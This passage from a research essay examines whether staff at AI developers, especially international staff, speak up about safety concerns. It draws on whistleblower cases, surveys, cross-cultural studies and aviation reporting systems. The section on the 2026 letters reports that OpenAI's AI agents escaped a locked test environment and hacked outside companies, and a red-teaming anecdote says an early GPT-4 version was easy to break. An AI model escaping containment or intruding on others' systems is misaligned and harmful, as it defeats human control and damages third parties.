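The bigger problem is that AIWI did not pick respondents at random. People who know a whistleblowing group, or who respond to its call for participants, probably think about the subject more than their colleagues do. They should therefore be more likely to know their company's policy, so the true share of unaware staff could well be above 55 per cent. But the survey may also have attracted people with a grievance, which would make the answers about trust too negative. The finding on awareness therefore seems more believable than the finding on trust.

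Some respondents also explained their reluctance. In AIWI's *AI Companies*, one said of their company's whistleblowing procedures that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination", such as a slightly worse performance review, which would be hard to prove under any policy. One former insider told AIWI that managers found out automatically when someone took the training on internal whistleblowing.

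AIWI campaigns for companies to publish their policies, so it has a stake in these results. According to Transformer, an AI company that Koch would not name sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign.

A newer survey, which AIWI developed with Coventry University, is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. All six are American-owned, and staff at Mistral and the Chinese developers cannot take part. To screen out impostors, AIWI asks trivial questions that only someone working in the industry could answer. It promises respondents that it collects no metadata, but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. A wary employee might notice this inconsistency. The survey's listed topics do not include nationality or country of work.

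### Which cases became public

AIWI also searched for whistleblowing cases at leading AI and technology companies and found more than 70. It has published 22 of them, six involving named people and 16 involving anonymous sources. The table shows the named cases.

| Who | Company | Concern | Route | Some of what followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack Poulson | Google | Censored search engine for China | Inside, then outside | He resigned; Google ended the project |
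| Timnit Gebru | Google | Executives blocked research on AI risks | Inside, then outside | Google pushed her out, then changed its AI ethics group |
| Lukasz Krupski | Tesla, Norway | Poor safety precautions; Autopilot | Inside, then outside | He won two court cases; he remains unemployed |
| Shane Jones | Microsoft | Violent and sexualised AI images | Inside, then outside | Microsoft updated safety features; he still works there |
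| Frances Haugen | Facebook | Harmful content spread by algorithms | Outside | Her testimony influenced EU and British laws |
| Daniel Kokotajlo and others | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | AI risks and limits on speaking about them | Outside | OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement terms |

On its website, AIWI lists four of the six as raising their concerns inside the company first, but its newsletter implies that all six did. The lower figure is safer because it comes from a case-by-case list. Either way, most of the six tried internal channels first. This fits a finding from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator, that three quarters of the people it rewarded for tips had first raised the matter at work. The reporter who wrote Transformer's article, who has worked with many whistleblowers, also found that they usually approach the press as a last resort.

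All of this evidence leaves out people whose employers fixed the problem, since they had no reason to go to a regulator or a reporter. It therefore does not show that internal channels usually fail.

AIWI also notes that every named case led to some change at the company. This is probably true only because of how the cases were found, since someone who complained without result and went back to work would not be on a list of well-known whistleblowers. The accounts are also one-sided, because AIWI asked the whistleblowers to review them but did not contact the companies.

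Krupski's case is the only named one that AIWI places mainly outside the United States and Britain. He worked in Norway, which was among the least deferential countries in the pilot surveys. AIWI says that Tesla put him under surveillance and sanctioned him after he reported safety problems. Tesla is an American company, and one case proves little, but this one shows that working in an egalitarian country does not guarantee that an employer will respond well to concerns.

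### Anonymous sources and their limits

The 16 anonymous cases date from March 2025 to February 2026. In its summary, AIWI attributes six to OpenAI and five to xAI, but the list in its *Anonymous Sources* has seven for OpenAI and six for xAI. Some of the cases have little to do with staff raising safety concerns. One is about delays in building data centres, and another relies on a former Pentagon official's account of an xAI contract.

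In April 2025, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that the company had cut safety evaluations of its main models from months to days. They said testers had worked on earlier versions of the models than those OpenAI released. AIWI reports that METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, corroborated the account, and that members of Congress began asking about OpenAI's safety practices.

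Reportedly, safety staff at xAI repeatedly warned managers that the company's tools could be used to make sexual images of children, and the managers did not listen. In February 2026, more than half a dozen former employees of xAI and its sister company X took documents to the Washington Post, and French police raided xAI's offices days later.

Employees who go to the press anonymously also risk being identified. The Information, a technology news site, reported in February 2026 that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff messages, emails and documents, and had given it news articles to help work out who had access to the leaked information. An employee who has mentioned a concern in a work chat may be easy to find.

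### A tester who went to the board

Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, has given an unusually detailed account of taking a concern up through OpenAI. In late 2022, as a customer rather than an employee, he joined the company's red team, a group that tries to make a model misbehave before release, and spent two months testing GPT-4. He found that the group had only about two dozen members and that a version OpenAI expected to refuse harmful requests was very easy to break. When he asked what safety standard the model had to meet before launch, nobody would tell him.

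Labenz asked friends in AI safety whether he was overreacting, and one suggested going to OpenAI's board. He told the staff he worked with that he would do so, then spoke to a board member. The member was confident they could get access to GPT-4 if they wanted it. Soon afterwards OpenAI removed Labenz from the programme for discussing the model with outsiders, which he admits doing. He also says OpenAI told him it would consider whom METR worked with when deciding whether to renew METR's access.

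A few weeks later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and Labenz saw that its safeguards were better than he had thought. He concluded that OpenAI had made itself look worse than it was by refusing to answer his questions. An explanation might have settled much of his concern before it reached the board. He has since praised OpenAI for giving outside testers more time and information.

This is only Labenz's account, and he had less to lose than an employee with shares and a salary. But uncertainty about going to the board seems to persist. Koch said staff at one company, which he would not name, were still unsure whether their employer allowed it.

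### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "right to warn"

In April 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI for two years, announced that he had left because he was worried about its direction. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, he confirmed in May that he had refused to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him from criticising the company. He expected his refusal to cost him shares that made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. News outlets valued the shares at $1.7 million to $2 million.

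On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing staff had to promise never to criticise OpenAI or reveal that the agreement existed, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not cancel anyone's vested shares. He apologised and said he had not known about the clause, but Vox reported that he and other senior leaders had approved it.

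OpenAI then dropped the restriction from its standard exit agreement and promised to release most former employees from it. More than 500 people may have signed, according to a post on the forum LessWrong, but only five have publicly confirmed their release. Anthropic removed similar terms from its severance agreements.

Former OpenAI staff who said nothing critical before May 2024 may have been content, loyal or afraid, or they may have signed one of these agreements, which they could not mention. Counting public critics would therefore have been a misleading way to compare companies.

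On 4 June, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism, to create anonymous channels for reporting risks, to support open criticism and not to retaliate against staff who disclose confidential information about risks.

The four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who still works there and leads a research team, was the only current employee of either company to sign by name.

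OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It said it already had an anonymous hotline. Google did not comment. In July, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's agreements illegally stopped staff from warning regulators. Five senators wrote to Altman about the complaint, but the SEC has not announced any action. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns that October. AIWI credits the affair with influencing California's SB 53, but concedes that nobody knows how direct the link was.

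### The letters of 2026

Early in 2026 the US government pressed AI companies to loosen their limits on military use. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their employers to resist, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept terms that Anthropic had refused, so the employees were publicly opposing a deal their own managers might soon make.

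The larger letter that summer, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), was less confrontational. Employees of frontier AI companies published it with 1,171 signatures a week after OpenAI disclosed, on 21 July, that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The number of signatures soon passed 1,200. The signatories warned that AI might begin to improve itself faster than people could understand or control, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development.

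Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories of the employee open letter did not ask any company to slow down immediately. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI responded that the world may at some point need to pace AI development and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman made a similar point on a podcast.

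The letter is good evidence that many people at these companies are worried, but poor evidence that they can challenge their bosses, because many of their bosses signed it too. Even a very deferential employee could have signed without contradicting anyone. At Anthropic, where several founders had signed, refusing might have been more awkward than signing.

### Two public resignations

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that "neither company is acting responsibly", meaning Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI. He accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself. According to Hopkins (2026), in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data.

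*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was right and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan. Senior employees rarely agree in public with someone who has just accused their company of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger's reply suggests that at least some of Anthropic's staff feel free to disagree openly with the company, but a junior engineer in a foreign office may feel less free than the head of a research team.

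David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, announced his resignation in The Atlantic on 3 October. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he thought AI companies were not "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule, and repeated the criticism in an NPR interview (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

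Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes the employee, Robinson, objecting to OpenAI's method of releasing models, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He argued that this approach guarantees periodic failures, which get larger as the models become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

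If Robinson is right, better reporting channels would not have solved the problem, because the people in charge already knew about the risks and accepted them. Resigning is what Hirschman called exit, the alternative to voice, although someone who resigns and publishes the reasons is using both.

The Wall Street Journal had earlier reported that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Nobody has reported a link to Robinson's departure. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether such a dismissal is ordinary discipline or punishment for speaking up, and colleagues deciding whether to raise a concern may not be able to either.

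### An anonymous account from Huawei

The best-documented case from a developer outside the United States and Britain is more about honesty than danger. At the end of June 2025, the Chinese company Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a language model it said it had trained itself. Within days, an anonymous group called HonestAGI posted an analysis on the code-sharing site GitHub. The group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the model's parameters and those in Qwen 2.5 14B, a model from Huawei's competitor Alibaba. It concluded that Huawei had adapted Alibaba's model instead of training its own from scratch.

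Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied this on 5 July, saying it had not built the model by further training another company's model and had followed the licence terms of the open-source code it used.

Then someone who claimed to work on the Pangu team posted a long account in Chinese, also on GitHub. The author described the lab's managers and internal projects to show that the account was real. According to the author, another group in the lab had made an earlier Pangu model by enlarging one of Alibaba's, then presented it as Huawei's own work. Team members wanted to report this through Huawei's business conduct channel, but the author had heard that a manager stopped them. More senior leaders supposedly found out and did nothing, because they also benefited from the good results. The author asked Huawei to remove their name from some of the Pangu technical reports.

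Nobody has publicly confirmed the insider's identity or main claims. Huawei's denial came before the insider's account and concerned a different model, so it does not address the claim about the earlier model. HonestAGI's figure is weaker evidence of copying than it appears, because models with similar designs and training methods may have similar parameters even if neither is a copy.

If the account is true, the staff recognised the problem, discussed it among themselves and tried to use the official channel before a manager blocked them, so they did not keep quiet out of deference. Former xAI employees described a similar experience in California. But this is a single case, and the writer may be as unusual among Huawei's staff as Kokotajlo was among OpenAI's.

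There seem to be no comparable public accounts from staff at AI developers in Japan, South Korea, India or France. AIWI's list includes a claim that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without a safety committee's approval. The claim came from an American reporter's research on Altman, and it is not known whether anyone in India objected.

### Who is missing from the record

If the engineer in Bengaluru persuaded the head of safety to delay the release and rerun the test, the only trace might be a few internal messages, and if she said nothing, there would be none. The public record would be the same in both cases, although the company's reporting system worked in the first and failed in the second. Outsiders cannot tell which happened unless the companies publish figures.

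AIWI looked mainly at American companies, and nearly all the press reports it cites are in English. Most of the known cases would therefore be American even if engineers in Seoul and San Francisco were equally likely to speak up, so the shortage of cases from Asia does not show that Asian staff keep quiet.

The cases contain little information about where the people involved come from. One signatory of *Pacing the Frontier*, Christian Ryan of Anthropic, mentions being a foreign national, but the published list gives only names, jobs and employers. The press identifies most of the anonymous sources only as current or former employees. The country that AIWI records for a case can also be misleading. AIWI lists the "right to warn" letter under the United States, although two signatories came from Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London.

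## Does the evidence on culture apply to the international staff of AI developers?

The evidence on culture applies only in part. Most research on culture and speaking up compares people who work in their own country, usually under managers from the same country. AI developers also employ many people who have moved abroad, and others whose managers are on another continent. Studies of such employees suggest that they speak up less to a boss from a very different culture, and that rank, fluency and the right to stay in the country also matter. Some features of AI work should widen cultural differences in speaking up and others should narrow them, but nobody has measured the net effect inside an AI developer.

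### Where the staff come from

There seems to be no public breakdown of any leading AI developer's staff by nationality, and counts by office are almost as scarce. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) puts the company's staff costs at about $107,000 per worker each month. This implies roughly 5,300 workers, but not how many of them work outside the United States or hold foreign passports. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns has special terms for staff in several places, including India and South Korea, but does not include staff numbers.

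The best substitute for data on developers' own staff is a count of authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference. Analysts use the country of an author's first degree as a rough guide to their origin. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that 31 per cent of the top researchers at American institutions in 2019 had a first degree from the United States, 27 per cent from China, and 11 per cent each from India and Europe. By 2022 the Chinese share was 38 per cent, according to the news site KrASIA. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* puts the combined American and Chinese share that year at 75 per cent, which leaves about 37 per cent for the Americans.

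The newest count, The Economist's *China is winning the AI talent race*, found that about 35 per cent of authors at American institutions in 2025 had a first degree from a Chinese university. It sampled 600 papers by almost 4,000 researchers, and its method differs from that of the earlier counts, so the small drop since 2022 may not reflect a real change.

If frontier developers hire in similar proportions, about a third of the researchers in their American offices began their studies in China. But the counts include university researchers, and they leave out engineers, lawyers and safety testers who don't publish papers.

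Many of these researchers have also lived abroad for a long time. Sheehan and Zhuang followed up 100 people with Chinese first degrees who worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 41 of them in companies, and ten had left for Chinese companies or universities. A survey of employees in Shenzhen may be a poor guide to someone who did a doctorate in Pittsburgh and has worked in California ever since.

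Newer arrivals may differ even more from the people they leave behind, as good jobs at home become more common. According to The Economist, the share of the researchers with Chinese first degrees who were working or studying in China rose from about a third in 2019 to 68 per cent in 2025. Both long residence abroad and self-selection should weaken the link between a person's country of origin and how readily they speak up. A developer could test this by comparing staff from the same country who moved abroad at different ages.

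The older research fits Chinese developers better. The Hoover Institution traced the careers of 356 researchers credited on papers by the Chinese developer DeepSeek and found that more than half had never had an affiliation outside China. Little is known about this group, although City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* puts about 37 per cent of the world's top AI researchers in China.

### When the boss comes from another culture

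In a culturally mixed workplace, an employee has to guess how the listener expects to hear a concern. Ng, Van Dyne and Ang (2019), in *Speaking out and speaking up in multicultural settings*, tested whether people speak up less when the listener's culture is further from their own. They measured cultural distance as the gap between two countries' scores on four of Hofstede's cultural dimensions. The distance is the same for an Indian employee with an American boss as for an American employee with an Indian boss, so the study tests the effect of cultural mismatch rather than deference.

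The main study covered 205 employees of a global organisation with offices in 43 countries. Supervisors rated how readily each employee suggested changes, and colleagues rated the employee's cultural intelligence, which means skill at dealing with people from other cultures.

Employees spoke up less to supervisors from more distant cultures. One extra standard deviation of cultural distance (1.55 units) was associated with a voice score about 0.26 points lower on a seven-point scale (0.17 × 1.55, using the published coefficient), or about a fifth of a standard deviation in voice. The drop was about 0.45 points among employees with low cultural intelligence, and there was no detectable drop among those with high cultural intelligence.

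A companion study of 303 students in 51 project teams at a university in Singapore found no overall link between cultural distance and speaking up to teammates. Only students with low cultural intelligence spoke up less when their teammates were culturally distant, and the effect was small. Ng and colleagues suggest that cultural distance matters more when speaking up to a boss because the stakes are higher. That is plausible, but students and employees differ in many other ways, and the study of employees didn't cover how they spoke to their peers.

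They also proposed that the effect arises because people who don't understand the other culture's rules doubt that speaking up will achieve anything. The data only just fit this explanation. Among employees with low cultural intelligence, this doubt accounted for about 0.03 of a total effect of 0.30, so the other nine tenths must have some other cause.

One possible explanation is that the supervisors missed some of what employees told them. Ng and colleagues note that people from hierarchical cultures tend to add more qualifiers and rely more on nonverbal cues. If the engineer in Bengaluru writes that "it may be worth confirming the number of runs", a manager in California may take it as a note about formatting. The manager would then rate the engineer as silent when the engineer had given a quiet warning. The result for Thursday's release is the same either way, but the remedy would be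 different. Researchers could distinguish silence from missed warnings by asking independent readers from each culture to judge the same messages.

The study has other limits. All 205 employees were on a course in intercultural leadership, so they may have been unusually interested in the subject. The researchers surveyed them only once, so the results cannot rule out that people get better at speaking up across cultures by doing it often. The questions were also about suggestions for change, not reports of problems.

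If the finding does carry over, a manager's nationality could matter as much as the office's location. Ng and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who differed culturally from their teammates spoke up less to the team's leader, unless the leader shared their nationality. American AI employs many Chinese-born researchers, and some of them presumably report to Chinese-born managers. For those pairs, country scores would predict a reluctance to speak up even though the two people understand each other well. A developer could check this by repeating the study with its own pairs of managers and staff.

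### Rank and nationality in the Emirates

About nine in ten of the United Arab Emirates' ten million residents are foreigners, so it is a good place to study how origin and status together affect employee voice. Haak-Saheem, Wilkinson and colleagues interviewed 71 foreign workers of 47 nationalities there, mostly in white-collar jobs, and 29 Emirati managers (*Expatriate voice*, 2024).

Western interviewees were generally more comfortable making suggestions, and some thought their employers had hired them to do so. Arab and Asian interviewees more often kept quiet. But Westerners also tended to hold the senior jobs, so the effects of rank and nationality are hard to separate. Haak-Saheem and colleagues argue that the two reinforce each other, since nationality often predicts status in the Emirates.

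Nationality alone does not explain the different views of two Indian men in the sample. One, a consultant and legal adviser, thought the law gave employees enough protection. The other, a bank teller, said his strategy was to "work hard and keep quiet". Two people are too few to support conclusions about India, but any explanation based on Indian culture has to account for both.

Some employees stayed silent because of how others treated them. An executive assistant from the Philippines explained that people where she worked did not regard Filipinos highly, and that things would be different for a white European or a local. If she is right, she stays quiet because she has correctly judged how people would receive her, whatever she learned about hierarchy at home. The Emirati managers did not confirm that nationality affected who spoke up. They may have been defending their workplaces, or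 they may not have noticed, since people they did not listen to would have had little reason to tell them.

Seniority gave limited protection, as several interviewees thought that even Western managers should not contradict the top leadership. They also said connections with powerful people, known locally as *wasta*, were more useful than official channels, which some distrusted. One said cameras monitored the suggestion boxes.

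The researchers found interviewees online and through referrals, and they did not count how many held each view. Conditions in the Emirates are harsher than in most places where AI developers work, since unions and strikes are illegal there and workers who take part can face deportation. The study is most relevant to G42, the AI company from Abu Dhabi. For developers elsewhere, it mainly raises the possibility that a gap between nationalities in speaking up reflects rank and prejudice. A developer could test this by comparing staff of different origins who have the same job level and manager.

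### Losing the job and the visa together

Many of the foreign workers in the Emirates needed a job to keep their residence visas, and they often gave this as a reason for silence. One said, "If I lose this job, I am not sure what would happen to me". Most also earned far more than they could at home, almost tax-free. The interviews are direct testimony that visa dependence discourages voice, but the researchers did not compare people who needed a visa with similar people who did not.

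American rules are less severe but create similar pressure. A foreign engineer on an H-1B, a common US visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change immigration status or leave the country. There seems to be no public figure for the share of staff at any frontier developer who depend on such a visa. A well-known researcher could probably find a new sponsor within a week, so the pressure should be greatest on junior and less specialised staff.

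The effects of visa dependence can be mistaken for cultural differences. US law limits the share of employment-based green cards, which give permanent residence, that can go to people born in any one country, so applicants born in India and China usually wait longest. If a survey at a Californian developer found that Indian and Chinese staff raised fewer concerns than Germans, the reason could be that they depend on employer-sponsored visas for longer. Comparing staff from the same country with and without permanent residence would show how much of the gap visa status explains.

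Foreign staff may also feel differently about going to the authorities. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey of university researchers in the United States who identified as Chinese, in which 42 per cent felt that the US government had racially profiled them. Chinese engineers and researchers also described customs officers searching their devices or those of people they knew. The survey did not ask about whistleblowing, but someone with such experiences might well hesitate to report to a federal agency, even when the law protects the report.

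### Raising a concern in a second language

Ng and colleagues studied a global organisation where employees worked in English, although 79 per cent were not native speakers. Employees who were more confident in their English spoke up more (a correlation of 0.25) and were more likely to think their supervisor took their ideas seriously (0.38).

Confidence in English mattered about as much as cultural distance. A one-standard-deviation difference in confidence was associated with a difference of about 0.23 points in voice, compared with 0.26 for cultural distance. Nearly a third of the language effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for whether employees thought their ideas would count. The employees rated their English at 5.9 out of 7 on average, so even fairly fluent speakers may hold back from speaking up.

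Senior staff can face this problem too. A Danish senior vice president in the Emirates described board meetings in which the members switched to Arabic among themselves, leaving him to wonder whether the subject was relevant to his job.

AI researchers publish in English and many have studied in it, so language is probably a smaller barrier for them than for most international staff. It may still matter in a fast meeting about a release, where speaking up means interrupting, but it may matter less in writing, where people have time to find the right words. Researchers could test this by asking staff to raise the same problem once in a live call and once in a message. If native and non-native speakers differ only in the call, fluency is a better explanation than culture.

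### How AI work differs from flying

Findings from cockpits may not apply in an AI developer's office, even to people who have never left their home country. The table compares the two settings, and its last column is an inference.

| | Cockpit | AI developer | Effect on cultural differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Immediate, visible and shared | Often uncertain, delayed and disputed | Probably larger |
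| Time and listeners | Minutes, and one captain to persuade | Days or months, and several people to tell | Unknown |
| Habits of the profession | Follow procedures, cross-check | Argue about evidence | Probably smaller |
| Type of decision | Mostly how to fly safely | Technical questions, but also whether to launch | Larger for launches |
| What the speaker risks | Own life, and standing with the captain | Pay, shares and perhaps a visa | Unknown |

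Cockpit recordings suggest that junior pilots from hierarchical countries mention hazards somewhat less often, even though both pilots share the danger and will soon know who was right. An engineer who knows that a model's test is missing runs faces no danger herself, and reasonable colleagues may disagree about whether those runs matter. If the model does cause harm, people may never trace it to that test. Habits about who is entitled to raise doubts can have more influence when the facts don't settle whether to speak.

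Uncertainty could also silence staff equally, whatever their culture. Many respondents to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's survey doubted that they could judge a risk, but the published results do not break down their answers by country. To test this, researchers could give staff in several offices the same flawed test report, randomly vary how certain and how close the harm seems, and ask each person what they would do. If the offices' answers differ more when the harm seems less certain or more distant, cockpit studies underestimate the effect of culture on AI safety reporting.

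An engineer at an AI developer has more time to raise a concern than a pilot does, and more people to raise it with. She can ask a friend whether she has misread the logs, write to someone in another team or report anonymously. A person who would never contradict a boss in a meeting might happily do any of these. Culture might therefore affect how people raise concerns but have little effect on whether they do, which would fit the South Korean students' strong preference for anonymous reporting. But more choice also makes it easier to put the matter off, or to assume that someone else will report it. A developer could investigate the effect of culture by recording concerns from every route, including conversations with managers, and comparing the mix of routes across offices.

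### People who argue for a living

Researchers get a lot of practice at disagreement. NeurIPS received more than 21,000 papers in 2025 and accepted about a quarter of them, according to The Economist, so most authors have had to answer criticism. People who dislike arguing may leave the field or never enter it. Since individuals within a country differ far more than country averages do, a profession that selects people willing to argue could easily have a smaller average gap between nationalities.

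That reasoning has two weak points. First, developers also employ many people who never went through peer review, including contractors, operations staff and some of those who run tests. Second, arguing about evidence is different from telling an executive not to launch. A colleague who points out a bug can usually prove it in a few minutes, but a launch decision involves weighing safety against revenue and competition, and everybody knows who makes it. Deference concerns that kind of authority, so a researcher who is blunt in code review might still stay silent in a launch meeting.

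Ng and colleagues' results fit this loosely, since cultural distance reduced voice to supervisors but not, overall, to teammates. Researchers could test it better by coding what the same people say in technical reviews and in launch reviews, as Noort and colleagues coded cockpit transcripts, and checking whether nationality predicts silence only in launch reviews.

Owning shares does not give staff much more say over a launch. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, describes a special class of employee stock that votes only on limited matters and carries no economic rights. A company owned by the founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, so employees who also hold ordinary shares cannot outvote the founders. An employee who already suspects that speaking up is futile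 may take this as confirmation, but there is no reason to expect that reaction to vary by country.

### Money as a reason for silence

Anthropic's staff bill gives some idea of what an employee may have to lose. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, describes that figure as monthly wages per person. But an employer's staff costs normally also include taxes, benefits and shares, and a few very large packages can raise the average. Most of Anthropic's staff probably earn well below that figure, and staff in cheaper countries may earn much less.

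Money can discourage employees from speaking up or make it easier. Few people would give up as much as Daniel Kokotajlo expected to lose by refusing OpenAI's exit terms. But an engineer who has already sold some shares can afford to annoy a manager or resign. If large sums keep people of every nationality quiet, cultural differences might look small in a survey because hardly anyone speaks up. If pay differs sharply between offices, the resulting differences in speaking up might be mistaken for cultural ones.

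A developer could compare how often the same employees raise concerns before and after they can sell their shares. The Associated Press reported Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026, in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, so its staff will be able to sell shares on the open market once any restrictions end. If employees in every office then raise more concerns, that would suggest money had discouraged them from speaking up. If concerns increase in California but not abroad, the company would still need to check who owned shares in each office before attributing the difference to culture.

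## How could a reporting system work for staff from many countries?

One reporting system could probably serve staff in many countries if it gave everyone the same protection and choice of reporting routes, while each office decided how to explain the system and who should be the local contact. The evidence is strongest for protection, because aviation authorities have changed the rules for people who report safety problems and counted reports before and after. There is less evidence for the other measures an AI developer might adopt, and there seems to be no public test of any of them at such a company.

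### Denmark before and after 2001

In 1997 Denmark's freedom of information law forced the country's aviation regulator to reveal the contents of safety reports. People filed half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of the regulator's directors. In 2000 the chairman of the air traffic controllers' association explained on national television what stopped controllers from reporting, and in 2001 parliament unanimously changed the law.

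Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper for the United Nations aviation agency, describes new rules that legally require pilots, controllers and mechanics to report incidents. The law forbids officials to disclose a report or to prosecute people on the basis of what they reported. Employers cannot discipline them for reporting either, provided the report arrives within 72 hours, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), an article in an online aviation safety library. The immunity does not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or drug and alcohol abuse.

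These rules make silence risky. If a controller lets two aircraft get too close, both the controller and the pilots must report it, and the controller gets immunity only by doing so. Even a very deferential controller therefore has a good reason to speak up.

Danish air traffic control had been receiving about 15 reports a year. In the first year under the new law it received 980, according to GAIN Working Group E, a panel of aviation safety specialists. Most of the increase probably came from kinds of incident that controllers had not reported before, since reports of aircraft getting too close to each other rose only about threefold, from 15 to between 40 and 50.

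Pilots' reports rose by more than 75 per cent, but some of the rise may have been a recovery from the earlier fall. If pilots were still filing half as many reports as in 1996, a 75 per cent rise would have brought reporting back to only 88 per cent of the 1996 level.

The law introduced the duty to report and the immunity together, so the increase does not show which mattered more. The fall after 1997 is better evidence about confidentiality, because confidentiality was the main thing that had changed. Prosecution also seems to reduce reporting. In 1998 an airliner taking off from Amsterdam had to brake because controllers had let another aircraft cross the runway. After prosecutors took three controllers to court, incident reports fell by half, according to the journalist Moxon, although the court did not punish the controllers.

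Denmark and the Netherlands both have low power distance scores, so people can be afraid to report in egalitarian countries too. Neither country's culture could have changed much in the two or three years it took for reporting to halve or recover.

More reports don't necessarily make flying safer. In Denmark, reports of private aircraft entering runways without permission rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 9 in 2006. The regulator had started a campaign on the problem in late 2002 and traced most of it to one airport with a complicated layout. Reports of all kinds averaged 308 a month up to March 2007, slightly above the 2002 rate, so the fall in runway reports probably meant fewer incidents rather than less reporting.

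### Why Taiwan received 50 reports and America 90,000

The American system began after TWA 514 hit a mountain in 1974. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) explains that another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but nobody had a way to warn pilots at other airlines.

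The FAA, the American aviation regulator, paid for a national reporting system and asked NASA to run it. The FAA recognised that pilots would be reluctant to trust a system run by the agency that punishes them, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the American pilots' association AOPA. Reporting is voluntary, and NASA removes names before sharing anything. The FAA waives penalties for some violations if the person sends NASA a report within 10 days and has had no violation in the previous five years, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month.

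Taiwan started a confidential reporting system in 1999, but it received at most 50 reports a year from 2011 to 2015 (Taipei Times, 2016). A legislator contrasted this with about 90,000 a year in the United States. Thomas Wang, who ran the council responsible for Taiwan's system, said that the United States received so many reports because special legislation protected the people who filed them. Taiwan offered anonymity instead. Culture could also explain some of the difference, since Taiwanese pilots were among the most accepting of hierarchy in the surveys by Helmreich and colleagues.

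The two totals also count different things. Yang (楊, 2025), in *參加「2024 國際飛安自願報告系統組織年會」出國報告*, a report for Taiwan's transport safety board on a meeting of national reporting systems, estimates that only about 15 per cent of American reports go directly to NASA. The rest come through programmes run by airlines and air traffic control. If the share was the same in 2016, NASA received about 13,500 direct reports. That is still 270 times as many as Taiwan received in its best year, though the United States has only about 14 times as many people. The United States also has many more private pilots, and pilots there who have broken a rule may file mainly to avoid a penalty. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns against treating the American counts as statistically valid data. Comparing the two countries cannot separate the effects of law from those of culture, so Denmark's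 figures, which come from a single country, are more useful.

Reporting systems in other countries have similar principles but different operators and legal protection.

| Country | Who runs the system | Protection for people who report |
|---|---|---|
| United States | NASA | Regulator waives some penalties if the report arrives within 10 days |
| South Korea | Public corporation | Law forbids revealing names; regulator may waive penalties after a report within 10 days |
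| Singapore | KPMG, a consultancy | Law limits the use of reports as evidence against the reporter |
| Britain | Charity | Regulator's promise, but no specific law |
| Taiwan | Transport accident investigators | Regulator's promise, but no specific law |

Yang thinks independent third parties can collect reports more easily, because staff worry less that the regulator will learn their names. A regulator can also collect reports successfully, as in Denmark, if the law limits what it can do with them.

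One reason to be cautious about copying aviation's reporting system is that immunity mainly helps people who admit their own mistakes. The engineer in Bengaluru would be reporting a decision that someone else may have made.

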